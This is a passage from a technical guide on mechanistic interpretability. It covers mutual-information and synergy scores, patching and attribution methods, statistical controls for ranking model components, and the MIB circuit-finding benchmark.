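A *shuffled control* is the most useful check. The analyst randomly reassigns the labels to the activations, which destroys any real relationship, and repeats the estimate with the same settings. In the earlier example with 30 bins, the shuffled scores would average 0.19 bits, so a unit with a score of 0.20 would no longer look informative. If neighboring tokens from the same text have similar activations and labels, the analyst should keep each text together when shuffling, because shuffling single tokens would make the control look more random than the real data.

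The control must also account for the number of units. With 10,000 irrelevant units, the highest score in that example would be about 0.25 bits, well above the average of 0.19. To test whether the top unit is informative, an analyst should therefore shuffle the labels for all the units at once, record the highest score, and repeat this many times.

Subtracting the average shuffled score is a common correction, but it can overcorrect. If every bin contains only one class, most combinations of bin and class never occur, so the upward bias is small. A unit that determines the class exactly would correctly score 3.32 bits, and subtracting 0.19 would make the score too low.

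Repeating the estimate with different numbers of samples also helps. In the independent example, the average score falls from 0.19 bits with 1,000 samples to 0.09 with 2,000 and 0.05 with 4,000. A score that keeps falling like this is mostly bias, while one that rises with ln N has probably hit a ceiling. A stable score may still be wrong, since the Gaussian formula can converge to the wrong value if its assumptions don't hold.

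Synthetic data can reveal that kind of error. The analyst generates paired data with known mutual information and roughly the same number of dimensions, samples and exact zeros as the real activations, then runs the same code on it. Testing several known values, including zero, shows whether the estimator orders them correctly, which matters more for a ranking than the exact values.

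## Whether mutual information identifies the components that matter

Ranking components by mutual information could be misleading because the score measures each component separately and does not reflect how later layers use it. This would be true even if an analyst could calculate mutual information exactly, without errors from binning or small samples.

### Units with misleading scores

A network can depend on a unit that, taken alone, has no mutual information with the label. Suppose A and B are independent units, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their exclusive-or (1 when exactly one of them is 1). Each unit alone has 0 bits of mutual information with the label. But if we fix A at 0 in a network that computes the exclusive-or, the output becomes B, which matches the label only half the time, no better than guessing. Fixing B at 0 lowers accuracy by the same amount.

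Now suppose A and B both copy a balanced binary label. Each carries 1 bit. The effect of setting A to 0 depends on the later unit that reads them. On an input with label 1:

| Later unit computes | Normal output | Output with A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The larger of A and B | 1 | 1 |
| The average of A and B | 1 | 0.5 |
| The smaller of A and B | 1 | 0 |

A and B have the same activations in all three networks, so they have the same mutual information with the label. The same is true of any other score calculated from these activations and labels alone.

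Venkatesh and colleagues give another counterexample, in which one unit acts as a gate for information that another unit carries. Let M be a fair binary variable and let W be independent of it. A later ReLU unit outputs max(0, M + W). Suppose W is 0 half the time and −2 the other half. When W is 0 the output equals M, and when W is −2 the output is always 0. W carries 0 bits about M, but it controls how much the output reveals:

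| Treatment of W | Information in the output about M |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.31 bits |
| Zero ablation (W fixed at 0) | 1 bit |
| Mean ablation (W fixed at −1) | 0 bits |

W matters under both interventions, but zero ablation lets all the information through and mean ablation blocks it.

### M-information flow

*Conditional mutual information* can detect the exclusive-or pair. It measures how much A adds for someone who already knows B:

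I(M;A|B) = I(M;A,B) − I(M;B)

This is 1 − 0 = 1 bit if M is the exclusive-or of A and B, and 1 − 1 = 0 bits if both units copy M.

Venkatesh and colleagues used this quantity in 2020 to define *M-information flow*, where M is the "message" the analyst wants to track. They wanted a measure under which information can't vanish from a system and later reappear. Ordinary mutual information doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose one unit holds a random bit R, another holds the exclusive-or of R and M, and the next layer combines them to recover M. Neither unit alone carries any information about M, so M seems to disappear and then return. The conditional mutual information between M and either unit, given the other, is 1 bit. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that their definition guarantees an unbroken path of information from input to output.

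To get a score for each unit, the 2021 version takes a maximum:

F(A) = the largest value of I(M;A|S) over all sets S of other units in the same layer

S may be empty, so F(A) is never smaller than A's ordinary mutual information with M. This corrects the score for the exclusive-or pair, but two copies of M still get 1 bit each, because the empty set gives the highest value for them. Taking the smallest value instead would give 0 to both the copies and the exclusive-or pair. The gate W still scores 0, because the other unit already carries all of M and W adds nothing to it. An analyst could detect this gate by choosing the network's output as the message, because W carries 0.31 bits about the output.

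Computing the maximum quickly becomes impractical as layers get wider. Each unit in a layer of n units requires checking 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets, which is 32 sets in a layer of six units and more than 500 billion in a layer of 40.

### Information flow and the effect of pruning

In 2021, Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether this measure predicts the effects of interventions. They trained 100 copies of each of four small networks from different random starting weights. Each network predicted a binary label from data that also contained a second binary variable, the protected attribute. In the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, the label was whether a person earned more than $50,000 and the attribute was the person's sex. They selected the data so that two-thirds of the men had high incomes and two-thirds of the women had low ones.

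They measured the flow of information about the label (accuracy flow) and about the protected attribute (bias flow). All the outgoing connections of a neuron carry the same activation, so they multiplied the neuron's flow by the size of each connection's weight:

flow on a connection = |w| × F(sending neuron)

They then cut each connection in turn and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and bias. Bias here means how much the network's prediction reveals about the protected attribute.

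The table gives the Pearson correlation between the flow on a connection and the change in accuracy or bias when that connection is cut. Most values are negative because cutting an important connection lowers accuracy or bias, which the study records as a negative change. A correlation of −1 would therefore mean perfect agreement, and a positive value means connections with more flow tended to matter less.

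| Network | Flow | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, small | Accuracy | −0.35 | −0.20 | | | |
| | Bias | −0.47 | −0.03 | | | |
| Adult, small | Accuracy | −0.77 | −0.11 | | | |
| | Bias | −0.52 | −0.18 | | | |
| Adult, larger | Accuracy | −0.57 | −0.51 | −0.04 | | |
| | Bias | −0.62 | −0.48 | −0.10 | | |
| MNIST digits | Accuracy | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
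| | Bias | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

The weights alone might explain much of the 0.77 correlation in size. In the first three networks, layer 1 is the connections from the input features, which in the small Adult network are education, working hours and age. All 100 networks used the same data, so each feature carries practically the same information in every network, and most of the variation in flow comes from the weights. Cutting a connection removes its weight times the activation it carries, so we would expect cutting larger weights to have more effect even if information were irrelevant. Venkatesh and colleagues don't report a correlation for the weights alone, so we can't tell how much the information contributed.

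The correlations were weakest in or near the last layer of each network. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the output, where two neurons represent one binary answer and cutting a connection affects only one of them. The small networks have a single hidden layer that feeds the output directly, which leaves two fair tests on hidden neurons. In the larger Adult network, the layer 2 correlations were fairly good, with magnitudes of 0.51 and 0.48. In the MNIST network, where layer 1 is the first hidden layer, no correlation in the expected direction was larger than 0.19, so flow explained less than 4% of the variance. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that a single connection rarely matters in such a large network, but that network had only six neurons in each hidden layer.

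Another of their experiments is better evidence that the information itself is useful. They ranked whole neurons by the ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow, with no weights in the formula, and gradually reduced the outgoing weights of the top-ranked ones. They also ranked single connections in a similar way. On the synthetic data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell by about 2. When they used the opposite ratio, accuracy eventually fell while bias increased. In the small Adult network, choosing at random gave results between those of the two rankings.

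### Rankings within and across layers

Amjad and colleagues tested rankings by removing neurons in groups, because removing a single neuron often has a negligible effect. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 copies for each setting. From each neuron's on/off state they computed three scores: its entropy, its mutual information with the class, and its *Kullback–Leibler selectivity*:

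KL selectivity = the largest KL divergence, over all classes, between the neuron's states on that class and its states on all inputs

Mutual information and KL selectivity can rank neurons differently. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is on for exactly one class has 0.47 bits of mutual information and a KL selectivity of 3.32 bits. A neuron that is on for exactly five classes scores 1 bit on both, so it ranks higher by mutual information and lower by KL selectivity.

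Amjad and colleagues set neurons to zero one after another, starting from the lowest or the highest score. If a ranking is good, removing the lowest-scoring neurons should do less damage than removing neurons at random, and removing the highest-scoring ones should do more.

Across the whole MNIST network, removing the neurons with the lowest mutual information first did more damage than removing neurons in a random order, and much more so in networks trained with dropout. Most of the low-scoring neurons were in the first hidden layer, so this removed the general features that the second layer depends on. Ranking neurons by KL selectivity did slightly better than a random order on MNIST, but not on FashionMNIST.

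The average neuron's mutual information with the class generally rose from layer to layer, even though a layer as a whole can't carry more information about the class than the layer before it. Suppose the first layer holds A and B from the exclusive-or example, and the second holds two copies of the answer. Each layer carries 1 bit about the answer in total, but A and B score 0 each and the copies score 1 each. Pruning by score across both layers would therefore remove A and B first and destroy the answer, while removing one of the copies might have no effect.

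When Amjad and colleagues ranked each layer separately, mutual information and KL selectivity generally worked in networks with ReLU neurons. The finding holds up less well in the details:

- In the second layer of the FashionMNIST network, removing the neurons with the lowest KL selectivity did more damage than a random order.
- In the second layer of the MNIST network and the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the rankings were barely better than a random order.
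- The relationship was weak in networks with sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and in networks trained with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training.

Some of the success on CIFAR-10 was also easy to achieve. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 neurons seemed to be active, and removing all the others made almost no difference. A neuron that is always off has no entropy and no mutual information with anything, so any of the three scores would rank it last, as would a count of how often each neuron fires.

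The fourth layer had many redundant neurons. Its 100 highest-scoring neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the network lost its ability to classify images only after the experimenters removed about 250. A neuron in the top 100 may therefore be dispensable as long as the next 150 are intact.

Pruning studies deal with this by updating the ranking as they remove components. Kadem and Zheng describe a study that removed the attention heads with the smallest effects from a transformer and tested the remaining heads again after each removal. An analyst can similarly use mutual information to pick the highest-scoring unit, then repeatedly add the unit with the most information given the ones already picked. The second of two copies then scores 0. But this procedure never finds the exclusive-or pair, because neither unit scores above 0 until the other has been picked.

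KL selectivity has a related problem. Amjad and colleagues point out that every neuron in a layer might get its highest value from the same easy class. Neurons shortlisted by this measure would then all detect that class, but together they might not distinguish the other classes.

### Splitting information into redundancy and synergy

*Partial information decomposition* (PID) handles copies and exclusive-or pairs together. It divides the information that two units carry about a target Y into four parts:

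I(A,B;Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

I(A;Y) = redundant + unique to A

I(B;Y) = redundant + unique to B

Redundant information is available from either unit alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. Two copies of a binary label have 1 bit of redundancy, and the exclusive-or pair has 1 bit of synergy. The conditional mutual information I(Y;A|B) is the sum of A's unique information and the synergy, so it detects the exclusive-or pair.

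These are three equations with four unknowns. Subtracting the second and third from the first gives

synergistic − redundant = I(A,B;Y) − I(A;Y) − I(B;Y)

so ordinary mutual information determines the difference. To find the two quantities separately, an analyst needs another rule. A common one sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y).

That rule can give odd results. Suppose there are four equally common classes, unit A distinguishes the first two from the last two, and unit B distinguishes the odd-numbered classes from the even-numbered ones. Each unit carries 1 bit about the class, and the pair carries 2. The rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information, and 1 bit of synergy, even though A and B are independent and provide different information, so it seems natural to call both bits unique. If the network loses A, it has to guess between two classes, so the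 bit of redundancy doesn't show that the network can do without A.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues for PID despite such difficulties. Riedl and Rosas want researchers who say that a system is more than the sum of its parts, as they often do, to show that the parts carry synergistic information about a relevant outcome. This would make the claim testable and allow comparison with similar claims about other systems. They also argue that redundancy makes a system robust, because the same information is available elsewhere, while synergy makes it fragile, because losing one part destroys the synergistic information. If so, synergy should help to identify important components.

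The argument from robustness depends on how the network uses the information. If two units each copy a label and a later unit takes the smaller of their values, all of their information about the label is redundant, but zeroing either one still destroys the answer. Redundancy shows that the information remains somewhere in the network when a unit is removed, but the later layers may not be able to use it.

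Riedl and Rosas acknowledge several other difficulties. Researchers have proposed many definitions of redundancy, but some of the properties they want from a definition are incompatible, so no definition is best for every purpose. The results also depend on what the analyst treats as a part, which target they choose and what period they measure over. The number of terms grows from 4 for two units to 18 for three and nearly 8 million for six, which makes the full decomposition impractical for six or more units.

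### The synergistic-core study

The most ambitious test in language models comes from Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They studied attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Their method has five steps:

1. Give the model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories such as grammar correction and simple arithmetic, and generate 100 tokens in response to each.
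2. At every token, record the length of each head's output vector. This gives a series of 100 numbers per head and prompt.
3. For every pair of heads, compute a synergy score and a redundancy score from the two series, and average them over the prompts.
4. Average each head's scores over all of its pairs.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first.

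The scores in step 3 come from *integrated information decomposition*, an extension of PID to systems that change over time. It divides the information that two heads' current activations carry about their activations at the next token into 16 parts, one for each way that the four kinds of information can persist or turn into another kind. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of these parts, synergy that stays synergy and redundancy that stays redundancy. Two heads have persistent synergy if, for example, each switches on and off at random but they tend to keep agreeing, or keep disagreeing, for many tokens in a row. Neither head alone then predicts anything about their activations at the next token, but the pair does. Two heads that switch on and off together and stay in each state for a while have persistent redundancy.

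The most synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers and the most redundant ones in the early and late layers. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. First, they ablated heads (or experts, in DeepSeek) from most to least synergistic and measured the KL divergence between the original and the ablated model's predictions. They gave both models the text that the original had generated, which kept early differences from compounding. In all four models, ablating in this order changed the predictions more than ablating in five random orders did. Second, they added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the most redundant heads or a random set, and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Noise in the synergistic heads lowered accuracy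 the most, and noise in the redundant heads lowered it the least. They show the sizes of these effects only in charts.

The paper's two effect sizes come from a training experiment. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned a small math model with reinforcement learning, updating only half of its heads, with five runs for each choice of heads. Updating the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than updating a random half (Hedges' g of about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among runs, so a value of 5 can reflect very consistent runs as well as a large gain. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The experiment tests which heads are most useful to train, not which heads the model relies on.

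The ablation results have a more serious limitation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't describe matching the random heads by layer, and the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers. The experiment may therefore have compared middle layers with a mixture of all layers. It's hard to guess which way this would bias the result, because they cite some studies that removed middle layers with little loss and others that found them crucial for difficult tasks. A layer-matched control like the one Wang used in GPT-2 would be fairer.

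It is also unclear why the score should predict importance for a particular task. Its target is the two heads' own activity at the next token, so the formula includes neither the right answer nor the model's output. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that representing a head's activity by the length of its output is a simplification. For instance, a head that copies "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another might produce outputs of the same length, and the score would not reflect the difference.

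Riedl and Rosas describe the synergistic heads as causally necessary for tasks that combine information. The ablations show that these heads matter more than randomly selected heads, but without a layer-matched control they don't show that synergy is the reason. Rosas also co-wrote the original study.

### Other tests in language models

A second group obtained the same ordering with a similar score. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, subtracted each head's average persistent redundancy from its average persistent synergy, without converting either to ranks. They then ablated increasing numbers of heads in Gemma3-12B-IT in order of this difference. Accuracy fell most when they started with the synergistic heads, less when they chose heads at random, and least when they started with the redundant ones. This is evidence that the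 result doesn't depend on one team's code. But the synergistic heads again tended to be in the middle layers, and the paper describes no layer-matched control for this test, so the larger drop in accuracy may be due to the heads' layers rather than their synergy.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the pattern of synergy across layers depended on which parts of the network they measured. When they used only the contributions of the MLP layers, synergy increased gradually toward the later intermediate layers. When they included attention as well, synergy peaked more sharply, in the intermediate-to-late layers.

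Both studies score only pairs. If three units determine a label through their exclusive-or, no pair of them carries information about it, so a pairwise score gives all three a synergy of zero. Bouchaffra's study of GPT-2 and BERT did score groups of three heads, but a ceiling on the estimates may explain those results. Its pairwise score is the mutual information between two heads, which can't measure synergy because it includes no third variable as a target. This score would be zero even for the exclusive-or pair.

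Another approach is to intervene on the components before analyzing their information. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) studies models that take both images and text. It replaces a head's output with a counterfactual version and discards the head if the layer's combined attention output hardly changes. It then measures how much visual and linguistic information the remaining heads carry. It reports that skipping this filtering step changed how heads were classified and the final performance. The intervention excludes heads that contribute almost nothing to their own layer, but a head that passes may still have no effect on the model's answer.

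The same study calls a head "information redundant" if its information hardly changes when the model receives image or text tokens. In partial information decomposition (PID), redundancy means that another component carries the same information. A head could be redundant in one sense but not the other, and neither kind of redundancy guarantees that ablating the head would be harmless.

The number of combinations also limits these methods. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The calculation for one pair is small, but repeating it for every pair on 60 prompts takes about 30 million decompositions. Ablating each head in turn would take only 1,000 forward passes per batch of prompts.

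## Confirming a shortlist and reporting the result

Suppose an analyst wants to find the components responsible for the "Mary" and "John" task in a model with 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers, as in Llama-3.1-8B. The analyst has 200 matched prompt pairs, measures the output by the logit difference, and patches corrupted activations into the clean run.

| Step | Forward passes | Backward passes |
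|---|---|---|
| Patch all 1,056 components | 1,056 × 200 = 211,200 | 0 |
| Score them all by attribution patching | 2 × 200 = 400 | 200 |
| Patch a shortlist of 50 | 50 × 200 = 10,000 | 0 |

Scoring everything and then patching 50 components takes about a twentieth of the compute needed to patch everything.

The analyst may not need a shortlist for attention heads. In *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), patching all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took 97 minutes on the slowest of five tasks. A shortlist saves far more work on neurons. Li and Subramani studied models with up to 350,208 neurons, and patching that many would take 70 million forward passes.

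### Estimating what the shortlist missed

The analyst patches the top 50 components and finds that 30 have an average effect of at least 0.1, the threshold chosen beforehand for calling a component important. The other 1,006 components remain untested, and some may have low scores only because the gradient was wrong.

Gradient methods miss some real connections. On 16 models from *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers built to contain known circuits, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that missed connections made up 75% of EAP-IG's errors and 72% of EAP's. These shares depend on each method's cutoff. The paper describes spurious connections as the worse problem in practice, but misses are worse for a shortlist that the analyst will patch anyway.

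To estimate the number of misses, the analyst patches a random sample of the low-ranked components. Suppose 2 of 100 turn out to be important. Then

estimated number missed = (2/100) × 1,006 ≈ 20

so the shortlist contained about 30 of 50 important components, or 60%. The estimate is rough. A 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 2 to 70. Even if the sample had contained no important components, there could easily be 28 among the 1,006, since a random sample of 100 would miss all 28 about one time in 20.

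The sample takes 20,000 forward passes, twice as many as the shortlist. The same number of passes would cover 400 components on 50 prompts each. If 8 of the 400 were important, the estimate would still be 20, but the interval would narrow to about 10 to 40. Using fewer prompts makes each measured effect noisier, but if a component's effect has a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts, its average over 50 prompts has a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough for a threshold of 0.1.

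Sampling more heavily just below the cutoff also helps, because misses are most likely there. Suppose the analyst patches 50 of the next 150 components and finds 3 important ones, then patches 50 of the remaining 856 and finds none. The estimated number of missed components is (3/50) × 150 + 0 = 9. The analyst must choose at random within each group and scale up each group separately. Pooling the two samples would give (3/100) × 1,006 ≈ 30, which is too high because the pooled sample over-represents components near the cutoff.

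If the estimate is uncomfortably large, the analyst can extend the shortlist or add components that the reliability score flags.

### When signals disagree

An analyst who has computed several signals can use the disagreements between them to decide what to test next.

| Pattern | Possible reasons | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High mutual information, gradient near zero | Nothing reads the information, the output is saturated, or another component has a copy | Patch the component alone, then together with others that carry the same information |
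| Large gradient, little variation | The output is sensitive to an activation that hardly changes on these prompts | Compare patching with zero ablation |
| Small effect alone, large effect in a group | Other components can substitute for it | Patch it while holding later components at their clean activations |

In the first case, a large effect from patching the component alone points to saturation. If the effect appears only when the analyst patches the group, the group probably contains a copy. If neither patch has an effect, the model probably doesn't use the information on this task. In the second case, a small patching effect and a large zero-ablation effect suggest that the component supplies a constant.

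Agreement between signals is weaker evidence when they are computed from some of the same quantities. EAP and EAP-IG use the same activation difference, so both can rank a component highly just because its activation changes a lot.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example of the third pattern. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the name movers had an effect of only 0.14 when patched alone, while their backups had an effect of 0.74. When the experimenters prevented compensation by holding later components at their clean activations, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. A ranking by ordinary patching would put the backups first, although they contribute mainly when the name movers fail.

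Testing every pair on a shortlist of 50 would take 1,225 × 200 = 245,000 forward passes, more than patching every component separately. Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed *JuntaLearner*, which searches for groups by gradient descent. Each head has a trainable number that controls how likely the method is to select it. The method patches random groups of heads, then adjusts the numbers so that groups with large joint effects become more likely. On Llama-3.1-8B, the groups start with 142 heads and shrink to 7. Training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On smaller models, JuntaLearner was the slower of the two.

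JuntaLearner's rankings were only slightly better than those from patching heads one at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the top-ranked heads in groups of increasing size and measured how much of the behavior disappeared, giving more weight to the smaller groups. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 with its standard settings, exact patching 0.64 and EAP 0.56. By this measure, replacing the gradient with exact patching helped much more than accounting for interactions.

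### How stable a ranking is

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits change when the data or the settings change. They looked for circuits of connections in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on IOI, subject–verb agreement and the Greater-Than task. They varied the prompts by paraphrasing them, by using new datasets of the same kind, and by *bootstrap resampling*, which draws prompts from the original set with replacement. They made 100 bootstrap datasets and repeated the whole search on each.

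| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index between circuits | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because resampling is supposed to imitate the variation between datasets of the same size. The new datasets may have been larger. The paraphrasing average also leaves out subject–verb agreement, so the rows don't cover the same tasks.

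Some of the variation in a connection's measured effect occurs even without approximation. Méloux and colleagues patched every connection exactly in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. They conclude that a connection's importance depends on the prompt and that gradient estimates add more noise.

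Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of that variation. With 200 prompts, a standard deviation of half the average gives a standard error of 0.5/√200, or 3.5% of the average. If the standard deviation equals the average, the standard error is still only 7%. Strong components should therefore keep roughly the same scores in a new sample, and most changes to the shortlist should involve components near the cutoff.

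Some of the circuits were also very small, so a small change lowers the Jaccard index a lot. If one connection in a six-connection circuit is replaced, the index falls to 5/7, or 0.71. Circuit size also contributed to the most extreme disagreements between methods. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits of nine and six connections had one in common, for an index of 0.071. Both disagreed with the full model on 69% or more of the prompts, so neither was a good circuit. On Greater-Than, changing two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections with an index of 0.086. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36.

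Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. That threshold seems reasonable for a shortlist of 50, where about five or six components can change, but too strict for a circuit of six.

An analyst who has saved every component's effect on every prompt can bootstrap the shortlist without running the network again. The analyst draws 200 prompts with replacement, averages each component's effects and ranks the components, then repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a component's ranks form its interval. Suppose three heads have average effects of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.29, and their effects vary independently across prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. The first head will almost always rank first. The other two will swap places in about a quarter of the samples, so the analyst shouldn't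 claim that either is more important.

Applying the same procedure to the attribution scores shows how often each component makes the top 50. If many prompts share a template, the analyst should resample whole templates, because 200 prompts from ten templates contain less independent evidence than 200 unrelated prompts.

### Held-out prompts and matched controls

The highest scores in a ranking tend to overstate the true effects of their components. Suppose 1,000 components each have a true average effect of zero, but their effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.15. If we average each component's effect over 200 prompts, the largest of the 1,000 averages will typically be about 0.03. The same component would probably average close to zero on new prompts.

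The analyst should therefore test the selected components on prompts that were not used to choose them. Patching all the components together takes only one forward pass per prompt. The test is better if the prompts use new names and objects than if they only put the old ones in new sentences.

Removing 30 components from a network may do damage whichever 30 they are, so the test also needs a control:

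1. For each selected head, choose an unselected head at random from the same layer.
2. Patch all the chosen heads together on the held-out prompts and record the effect.
3. Repeat with 99 different random sets.
4. Compare the effect of the selected set with all 99.

The test takes 19,800 forward passes. If the selected set were no different from a randomly chosen one, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of doing more damage than every control. The procedure doesn't work for MLPs, because each layer has only one, which leaves no others in that layer to serve as controls. The analyst can use MLPs from neighboring layers instead, or test the heads and MLPs separately.

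Li and Subramani used this kind of control in their study of circuit consistency and specificity, which covered six tasks and five models. They ablated each circuit on 200 held-out prompts and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. Ablating the circuit reduced accuracy clearly more than ablating the random set on most tasks, but not on Boolean logic.

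A matched control shows that a set matters for the task, but the set may matter just as much for other tasks. For each task, Li and Subramani checked this by also ablating the circuits they had found for the other five. With EAP-IG and whole components, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other circuits. With RelP the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, even though they varied so much between prompts.

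The low specificity is partly due to the size of the sets. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so a list of the top 10% has about 23 entries. In the EAP-IG circuits of the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components were MLP blocks. At those rates, a circuit of 20 components would include about 19 of the 26 blocks, and any two such circuits would share at least 12. Only seven blocks would remain for a control that needs 19, so the controls for Gemma can hardly have matched. The analyst in our example has a model with 32 MLP layers and should check how many of them are on the shortlist before claiming that it is specific to names.

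Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same problem with attention heads alone. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest disrupted four of five tasks about as much as the best methods did. But for three of the five, removing the heads damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target task. Testing for this damage takes another 200 forward passes for each extra task.

### Faithfulness and the MIB benchmark

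Faithfulness tests the set in the other direction, by patching everything outside it. Suppose the average logit difference is 4 in the normal model and −4 when the analyst patches every component. With everything outside the selected set patched, it is 3, so

faithfulness = (3 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.875

If the analyst instead patches only the selected set and the logit difference falls from 4 to −1, the loss is (4 − (−1))/8 = 0.625 of the full effect. The set supports most of the behavior, but components outside it preserve some when the set is patched.

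The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB) uses faithfulness to compare methods for finding circuits. Its four tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and the school science questions of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the benchmark includes only combinations of model and task where the model's accuracy is at least 75%.

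Each method produces circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the network's connections upward. MIB plots faithfulness against size and computes two scores: *CPR*, the area under the curve (higher is better), and *CMD*, the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). A random order scores about 0.25 on CPR and about 0.75 on CMD. The table gives results on the private test set. For EAP-IG, it shows the version that blends the inputs.

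| Task and model | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The two scores can't come from the same circuits. If average faithfulness is 1.85, the curve is at least 0.85 away from 1 on average, so the CMD can't be 0.03. This is probably because the CPR entries select connections by signed score, which leaves out those that lower performance, while the CMD entries select them by absolute score.

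Rankings of whole components did worse than rankings of connections. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports an average CMD of 0.41 over the five tasks in Llama 3.1 for components scored by integrated gradients, compared with the roughly 0.10 that Arad and colleagues report for EAP-IG on connections. MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so a few components are enough to reach the size limit for a small circuit. A poor score for a component ranking therefore doesn't show that its order is wrong.

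MIB has also tested a method based on activations, the *information flow routes* of Ferrando and Voita. It scores a connection by how close the sender's contribution is to the total that the receiver gets:

proximity = max(0, ‖total‖ − ‖total − contribution‖)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values. If the total is (4, 2) and two heads contribute (3, 2) and (1, 0), their proximities are 5 and 1, so they get 5/6 and 1/6 of the importance. The method needs no gradient or corrupted prompt. That also means it can't tell whether the first head would write (3, 2) whichever name was correct, in which case patching it would change nothing. In MIB's original comparison, methods based on attribution or learned masks outperformed the other approaches.

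Entrants to the 2025 shared task improved on EAP-IG in several cases. One team resampled the training data and dropped connections whose scores changed sign between samples. This method got some of the best CMD scores, although it did worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama (0.45 compared with 0.14). Another team averaged the scores of several methods and got a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2, the highest of the shared-task entries.

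By September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This means that its circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested its released circuits on the public test set in October and found an average CMD of about 0.92, worse than a random order would normally get. A single run of JuntaLearner averaged about 0.24. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have an interest in the comparison, but a high CMD for *Matryoshka attribution* is consistent with its CPR, since a curve that rises far above 1 must have a large CMD.

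The leading method's small circuits recovered the behavior sooner than JuntaLearner's did, but this strength barely raises its CPR. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the network determine half of the CPR, while those with 0.1% to 1% determine less than 1% of it. *Matryoshka attribution* points out this flaw and proposes another metric that weights circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and counts how often the circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one.

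The leaderboard gives the analyst in our example limited help in choosing a signal. A method with a high CPR is good at finding components that support the right answer. CMD is more relevant for describing what the model normally does, including the heads that oppose that answer.

### What to state in a report

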